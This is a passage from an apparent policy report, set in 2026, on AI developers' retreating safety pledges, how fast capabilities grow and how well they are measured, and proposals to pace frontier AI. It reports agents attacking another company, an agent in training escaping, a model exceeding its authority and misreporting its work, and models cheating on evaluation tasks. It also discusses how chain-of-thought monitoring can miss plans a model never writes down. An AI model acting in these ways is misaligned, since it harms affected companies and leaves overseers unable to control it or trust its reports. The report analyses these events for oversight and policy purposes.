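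Consumer protection law might also apply. It often covers misleading public claims, so a company might have to answer for a safety promise that no AI law mentions. In August 2026 a group of states wrote to OpenAI that it "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection law, in connection with the attack on Hugging Face. But the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) is an allegation, and the states, too, had to rely for part of their evidence on what unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's training were willing to reveal.

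### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the company's 2023 pledge to pause with narrower commitments that depend on what its competitors do.

Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but these tests do not establish that the risk is high. Laboratory studies could provide more evidence, but stronger models are available before the studies finish. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

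Anthropic mainly argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful developers will set the pace. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic withdrew the promise in anticipation of this situation, but acknowledges in the policy that it "has not yet arisen".

Semafor also quotes a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would later want to get free, and critics argue similarly that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic writes that it expected from the start that the later safeguards might be beyond any single company, but it made the promise anyway and hoped for help. One of the institute's reviewers judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across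 the board". This is plausible, because Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and they may follow its retreat too.

In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change and gave its reasons. It could have kept the promise and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. The old pledge was also weaker than it sounded. Stelling and colleagues found that the earlier version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, on the ground that Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk.

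In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. The public therefore learns more than before, but the goals are not binding and Anthropic assesses its own progress. Anthropic also revises the policy often: four times in the policy's first 29 months, counting version 3.0, and four more times by 8 July.

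### Weaker wording elsewhere

The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have set up a lasting replacement.

OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues compared the second and third versions of Google DeepMind's framework line by line. In the second, the company wrote that it *would* update a safety case as it learned more about threats, and in the third it changed *would* to *may*. It also removed the names of the three internal councils responsible for oversight, and the figure it had given as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, a doubling of the earlier rate. A new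 passage lets the company consider how much risk a release adds to the risk competitors already cause. xAI went further between its draft of February 2025 and its final text that August. It dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and made it optional to notify the police immediately, which the draft had required.

Some developers have instead moved toward stricter rules. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added risks from manipulation, misaligned models and internal use. OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025 but asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026, though an expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

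The clauses about competitors are the most worrying, because if one developer lowers its safeguards, the others may lower theirs without breaking any promise.

### Costly restraint without a legal duty

Developers also held back in 2026 when the law didn't require it. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off the open market, and OpenAI suspended some of its training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Earlier in the year, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. A company that cared only about its image would probably have chosen a less expensive way to improve it.

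Outsiders could confirm that the models did not go on general sale and that the contract ended, but not whether OpenAI's training runs had stopped, how much the pause cost, or whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have been ready in October anyway. OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked another company, when continuing as usual would also have brought legal and political risks. No published rule clearly required these decisions, so nobody can count on the company making them again.

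Sometimes the developer cannot check either. The institute reports that Dario Amodei was asked about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a person made the final decision.

### Why two careful companies might still race

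Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between caution and speed. Each number is the value a company places on an outcome, including its own safety.

| | B is cautious | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is cautious, A does better by being cautious too, getting 4 instead of 3. If B is fast, A does better by being fast, getting 2 instead of 0. The same is true for B. Both would like to get 4 each, but A has to choose before it knows what B is doing.

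Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will be cautious. Caution is then worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 to A on average, while speed is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6. A therefore races, and so does B if it has the same doubts. Each gets 2, although neither wanted a race. A must be more than two-thirds sure that B will be cautious before caution is the better choice. A promise from B would not help much, since a company that intended to race could make the same promise.

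If an inspector catches a racing company three times in four, early enough for the other to speed up and get 2 instead of 0, A's caution is worth an average of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 when B races. With the same 60% confidence that B will be cautious, A can expect 2.4 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 3.0 from caution, compared with 2.6 from racing. A now needs only one-third confidence in B's caution to prefer being cautious. B also has less reason to race, because its average gain against a company that starts cautiously but speeds up if B is caught falls from 3 to 2.25.

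The companies might be greedier than this, valuing a lead over a cautious rival at 5. Each would then do better by racing, whatever the other did, and without inspection nobody should believe a promise of caution. With an inspector who catches three racers in four, racing against a watchful rival would be worth 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.75 on average, still less than the 4 from shared caution. But poor inspection could fail completely. If the inspector caught only one racer in four, racing would be worth 4.25 on average, which is less than without inspection but more than shared caution.

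The developers' statements fit the first version. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have expressed support for a possible pause, provided that others stop at the same time and everyone can verify it. Anthropic likewise says its commitments about competitors apply where it "can be confident" that other developers are meeting the same standard. At present nobody can give it that confidence, because embedded evaluators examine one company at a time, under terms that each company agrees to and that vary between companies.

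Anthropic itself writes that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether the arguments are good enough. Those third parties would also have to cover developers that have made no commitments, such as DeepSeek, which has no published safety framework. If they cannot inspect one developer, the others can only guess what it is doing.

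## Do safeguards and rules keep pace with capability growth?

Even if every developer kept its promises and an inspector confirmed it, the promises could fall behind new capabilities, because people write rules and build safeguards for the models they know. "Keeping pace" can mean several things. A legislator may want a rule to take effect before the capability it governs appears, while an evaluator needs tests that can still measure the newest model. For the public, it means that residual risk, the danger that remains after safeguards, does not rise as models improve. A government can succeed in one respect and fail in another. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the law's reporting duty did not cover the attack.

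### How fast capability is growing

The best-known measure of capability growth is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives a model the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long a task takes people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, by this measure, Claude Opus 3 could do tasks that take people four minutes in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that.

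Over the longer series, which begins in 2019, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Several readings from 2026 put the recent doubling time at about four months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's corrected figure for the period since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. The horizon grows 8-fold in a year if it doubles every four months, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven.

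Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year. OpenAI's own version has risen at a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The index is fairly consistent with METR's time horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. Fourteen points a year would then mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. This confirmation is weaker than it looks, because the rule comes from the same models that METR tested. AISI's tests in May 2026 also showed models improving at hacking faster than the earlier trend.

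METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project could finish in that time, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do whatever an employee does in two hours. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic because a program can score them all, they involve no other people or agents, and few of them penalize mistakes. He also considers the sample of people METR timed too small and too biased.

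A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons was less impressive than it looked, and later growth may be more impressive than it looks.

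### The arithmetic of legal delay

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the audits it requires begin in 2028, about 18 months later. In 18 months, the time horizon grows about 23-fold if it doubles every four months and about 6-fold if it doubles every seven. Starting from 16 hours, it would reach about nine working weeks at the faster rate and about two and a half at the slower one.

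The same calculation works for other laws:

| Delay | Length | Horizon growth, doubling every 4 months | Horizon growth, doubling every 7 months | Index points, at 14 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, signature to first duties | 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.5 |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models to enforcement | 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold | 14 |
| Illinois SB 315, signature to first audits | 18 months | 23-fold | 6-fold | 21 |

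None of these figures measures risk. A model with a horizon 23 times longer is not 23 times as dangerous, because the harm it can do also depends on its access, its safeguards and the people using it. Models can already cause some harms without further growth in capability, as Hugging Face found. Other harms may depend on one skill that improves faster or slower than average.

The harm from a delay depends on whether a dangerous capability arrives before the delay ends. Suppose a model needs a 100-hour horizon to cause some serious harm without help. Starting from 16 hours, that would take 2.6 doublings. At the faster rate, the model would reach 100 hours in less than 11 months, about seven months before the first Illinois audits. At the slower rate, it would take about 18 and a half months, and the audits would begin just in time. Legislators who can't tell which rate will hold can't know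 whether their timetable is adequate.

Amodei worried in June that early government action was "at least a year out of step" with AI. He runs a company that wants particular laws, but scientific advisers have also struggled to keep up. The annual International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, and by October its chair and two colleagues had published an update, explaining that one report a year could not capture the pace of change. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl also observed, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, that recent gains had come largely without bigger training runs. Laws whose thresholds count training operations therefore fall further behind.

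A duty to keep and follow a safety framework stays useful longer than a fixed number in a statute, because changing the number usually requires another vote. An Illinois auditor in 2028 will compare a developer's conduct with the framework then in force, which the developer can update whenever it discovers a new danger. Ziosi and colleagues value the same flexibility in California's law.

A developer can weaken a framework it wrote itself, as several have done. A threshold set in law may become outdated, but a company cannot quietly raise it. Legislators could keep the flexible duty to write a framework, set a minimum for what it must contain, and let a regulator raise that minimum without new legislation. This would need more expertise in government than most states have.

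### Tests that wear out

Laws and frameworks that depend on a capability threshold need a way to tell when a model has reached it. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To locate a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model can do and harder ones that it cannot. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6's limit was difficult to find because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", and its 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. That is a more than twelvefold range, equivalent to more than 14 months of progress if the limit doubles every four months.

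METR (2026) had introduced that set of tasks on 29 January, 99 days before the warning, partly to include longer tasks, and used it to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models. Cheating makes results on the longest tasks even harder to interpret. According to Metavert, reviewers judged that at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks of more than eight hours were illegitimate.

Other tests have become saturated almost as quickly, meaning that they can no longer distinguish the best models from one another. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Anthropic reports that CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research results, went from a success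 rate of about 20% to saturation in 15 months.

METR responded in November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. On tasks that a program can check, the time horizon is still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For instance, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

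Longer tasks also take more labour to prepare. If three people each attempt a 16-hour task so that METR can time them, they work a combined 48 hours. If the horizon grows 8-fold in a year, the equivalent task takes 128 hours and their combined time rises to 384 hours, or nearly ten working weeks of labour. Where METR has no reliable timings, it already relies on experts' estimates, which save labour but add error.

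A developer whose tests are no longer informative can assume the worst and apply its strictest safeguards, which is roughly what OpenAI did with Astra in August. It can also rely on weaker evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff to argue that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these answers very little weight.

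### Are safeguards getting stronger fast enough?

Some safeguards have clearly improved. AISI found in its trends report that its experts took far longer than before to get past the protections of the best-defended models, although they still succeeded with every system they tested.

Safeguards have to improve at least as fast as exposure grows to keep residual risk level. OpenAI's agents used to do half a working day's work per researcher each day, and they now do 5.7 working days' worth, more than 11 times as much. If each hour of agent work became half as likely to cause a serious failure, OpenAI would still have nearly six times as many serious failures per researcher. The failure rate would have to drop more than 11-fold to keep that number constant, and even further to keep the total damage constant if more capable agents do more damage per failure.

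People are also devoting more effort to safety. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Much of the increase followed the attack on Hugging Face, so it was partly a reaction to harm. It is large for human labour but small compared with the growth in the agents' work.

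Monitoring a model's written reasoning may be getting less effective as a safeguard. It cannot catch a plan that the model never needs to write, and the amount a model can do without writing anything down has grown faster than some researchers expected. *Think Fast*, a study with data up to April 2026, measured the time horizon of models that had to answer without a chain of thought, and projected that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up, puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. The estimate is rough because Astra nearly exhausted this set of tasks too.

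### Can AI systems do the safety research?

Safety work might keep up with capability growth if AI accelerates it as much as everything else. The best evidence for this is an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The question matters because people may soon have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and a weak model can stand in for them in a test.

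In the experiment, researchers scored each method of supervision by how much it recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80% correct, for example, a method that produced 70% would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered 23%. The agents proposed ideas, tested them, shared their findings and tried again, and recovered 97%. In the example above, the humans' method would get 64.6% of answers right and the agents' method 79.4%. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 of computing power. That is $22.50 an hour, less than most researchers cost.

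The result has serious limits. It did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and those steps are much of what makes safety research difficult. Nobody has a way to score whether a model would betray its makers in a situation they have not thought of. A company that relies on agents for its safety research also needs an independent way to check their results.

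*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 29% of those that involved building environments for training and evaluating models. Together with METR's failed attempt to get useful evaluations from models, this suggests that AI can already help people monitor AI but is much less able to devise new tests, which people are running out of.

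Human review capacity also limits how well safeguards keep pace. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, with Claude writing most of it. If review time stayed the same, reviewers would have an eighth as much time for each line. Anthropic therefore has a Claude reviewer read every proposed change. It estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, which is useful but means other checks are still needed to find the rest.

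### Has AI doubled the pace of research at Anthropic?

The trends might exaggerate how fast developers are moving. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly claimed in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. The company's early-warning threshold applies at a factor of two. By the time it reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

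Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold and, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

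METR also made its own estimate, for which the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was about twice as fast, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

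These figures are closer to Anthropic's claim than the headlines suggested. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI would have multiplied it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. By that measure, AI had still not doubled the pace by October, although the pace had roughly doubled compared with Anthropic's past progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concludes that the threshold "has already been crossed".

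The estimate may be too high or too low. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the figure could also prove too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it.

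Outsiders cannot settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing it could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, and promised a report with the company's own analysis, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That reason is respectable, but the redactions leave the public unable to verify whether one of the most important thresholds in AI has been crossed. METR's verdict on the models of 15 July came on 5 November, a delay of 113 days, which is not much less than a doubling time.

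### Evidence from real work

Naam argues more broadly that benchmarks are misleading. He calculates that agents doing actual research tasks inside the companies succeed 80% of the time only if the task would take a person about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also calculates that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. He adjusted that figure upwards, in the agents' favour, to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

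OpenAI says its agents' work often needs close supervision because a task that looks finished can contain errors that take people a long time to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI's researchers also say the main ideas behind its recent models still came mostly from people.

Yet the same data show rapid growth at lower levels of reliability. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October, they completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The length of task they could complete 23% of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months. The comparison is rough, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, but it does not look like stagnation.

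How much reliability matters depends on the danger. A hospital that wants to rely on an agent needs it to be right nearly every time, so Naam's figures suggest that dependence on AI will grow more slowly than the benchmarks imply. But a success rate of 50% or even 5% is already a problem for misuse, because an attacker can try a hundred times and needs to succeed only once. The same applies to agents that keep trying to get out of a test environment.

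Progress might also slow for physical or technical reasons. Anthropic describes a scenario in which chips, electricity or network capacity run short, or good research judgement turns out to need a new idea rather than more computing power. Developers have also gained a lot by moving computing power into reinforcement learning, but they cannot keep increasing its share once it takes up a large part of the budget. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because none of its measures has levelled off yet. That is weak evidence, since a curve can look exponential until it flattens.

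However, cautious forecasts have not done well recently. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this already seemed much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours within weeks. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

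Firms and public bodies adopt AI more slowly than developers improve it. Bengio and his two co-authors point out that people need time to fit AI into their work, and that gains on benchmarks do not always carry over to real problems. Slow adoption gives governments more time to prepare for dependence on AI in offices and hospitals, but it does not affect what a developer's own agents do before release.

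### What would show the gap closing

Evaluators would be catching up if they could estimate a new model's time horizon with an interval no wider than one doubling before its developer began to rely on the model. For Opus 4.6, the interval covered more than three and a half doublings. It would also be a good sign if a difficult new benchmark stayed difficult for two years while developers kept improving their models.

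Legal rules are keeping pace if regulators or auditors find dangerous weaknesses before they cause incidents, and if officials can change a threshold in less time than AI capability takes to double. A growing number of AI laws would by itself be little evidence of this.

The most useful evidence on safeguards would be the number of serious incidents, together with the amount of work agents do. If agent use grows tenfold while the number of incidents falls, and outsiders can confirm that developers are still looking just as hard, residual risk is probably falling too. OpenAI's detection time fell from days in July to minutes in September, which is encouraging. It would be real progress if evaluators confirmed similarly quick detection at several developers, including for agents that try to conceal their actions.

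Automated safety research needs a harder test than the one it has passed. Agents would have to tackle a problem without a ready-made score and find a method that still works on a full-sized commercial model. People outside the company would then have to reproduce the result.

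## Should capability growth be slowed so that safeguards can catch up?

Developers could also slow capability growth until safeguards catch up. Dario Amodei argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, which is unusual for the head of a company that sells frontier models.

Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's models had also broken into three companies, which Google disclosed only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

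Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he does not want training to stop. He thought the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter made little sense, because models then could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, and researchers would have had little to study. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can observe. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on alignment.

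Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The second step needs government help because rivals that agree to slow down together may break competition law. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Amodei asks for an antitrust waiver, and that his plan for China has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his essay within 48 hours. The essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies.

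### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei followed this with an outline for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, summarises its five principles in detail:

1. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. They would disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive evidence with evaluators or regulators.
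2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. They would also test how well a developer protects its weights and secret methods. The government could block training, internal use or release if it found an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, either from the government or from a licensed private organisation.
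4. A significantly more capable model would have to wait, for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", before it could help to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds with matching safety and security requirements. It would block the training or deployment of any model that passed a threshold without meeting them.

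The fifth principle goes well beyond the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October, which would have let the government stop a model only if it threatened great harm in the near future. Amodei also wants states free to go further than federal law in most areas, whereas the October draft would have overridden several kinds of state rule. Mowshowitz quotes him as adding that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability.

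The waiting period is the most novel of the five. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Research on alignment and security would probably be exempt.

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the limit that Amodei, its CEO, wants in law. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, the company will wait 14 days before it uses an advanced new model to help build the next one. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a model from starting on its successor at once. He does not want Anthropic to go as far alone as the law would require, which is consistent with his argument about competition but leaves his main proposal untested.

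Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining was due to start in November and will now start in January, at least six weeks later. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if safety and security don't progress enough. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling these "costly delays", but adds that Anthropic had kept releasing new models in recent months.

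WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. If nobody else slowed down, the delay would use up 12% to 23% of a lead of that size over China.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

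Setting a limit requires choosing what to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure on 22 November in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. Suppose the next token is "mat" and the model gave it a 25% chance. The model's perplexity on that token is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave "mat" a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2. For a longer text, perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the chances the model gave each token. If it gave two successive tokens chances of 50% and 12.5%, their geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.125) = 25%, and the perplexity is again 4.

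OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, so a perfect predictor would score 0. Its main test text is its own computer code, on which GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's recent models score below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model assigned to the right token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%, but he does not know what they will be.

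Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, measured by perplexity and other tests, and to stay within it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They might, for example, need a replacement for monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He considers this urgent because AI could begin to find better pretraining methods as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment too, but probably not fast enough to make the full acceleration in pretraining safe. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Sam Altman backed the proposal. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date.

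OpenAI turned the idea into company policy on 30 November, proposing "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Its reason was that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the test for the first threshold should focus on monitorability. Monitorability is a sensible place to start, since Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. But OpenAI does not say in the statement how monitorable a model must be, or who would judge.

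Perplexity has some advantages as a measure of capability. Tests of particular skills stop being useful within a year or two, whereas OpenAI has tracked perplexity since its early models. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power does not account for.

The greatest weakness of a limit based on perplexity is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside perplexity, but the limit would then depend again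 on tests that become less useful over time.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, as Microsoft's AI chief has objected, because each company tests on its own text and divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose model A scores 0.8 per token and its tokens average four characters, while model B scores 0.9 and its tokens average five. Lower scores are better, so A leads per token, but B predicts the text better because it scores 0.18 per character to A's 0.20. A neutral body could make the scores comparable in these respects by scoring every model per character on the same secret text. Allowing for a model that predicts code well and ordinary prose badly would be harder.

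Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach it. If so, later limits would have to be closer together to keep the jumps in ability between them from growing.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have already stopped or delayed some of their own work:

| Date | Developer | What it stopped | Stated reason | Outcome |
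|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work with GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity | OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September |
| Disclosed 18 August | OpenAI | Some training, for two weeks | Safety work after the attack on Hugging Face | An agent in training escaped again on 20 September |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | Training resumed with internet access blocked |
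| Late September | OpenAI | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority and misreported its work | OpenAI shelved the release |
| November to January at the earliest | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | More time for security and alignment | Still in force on 30 November |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Safety and security should keep pace | No end date in Amodei's announcement, as reported |

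OpenAI says it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after its pause began, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, which fits neither an 11-day pause nor OpenAI's earlier account.

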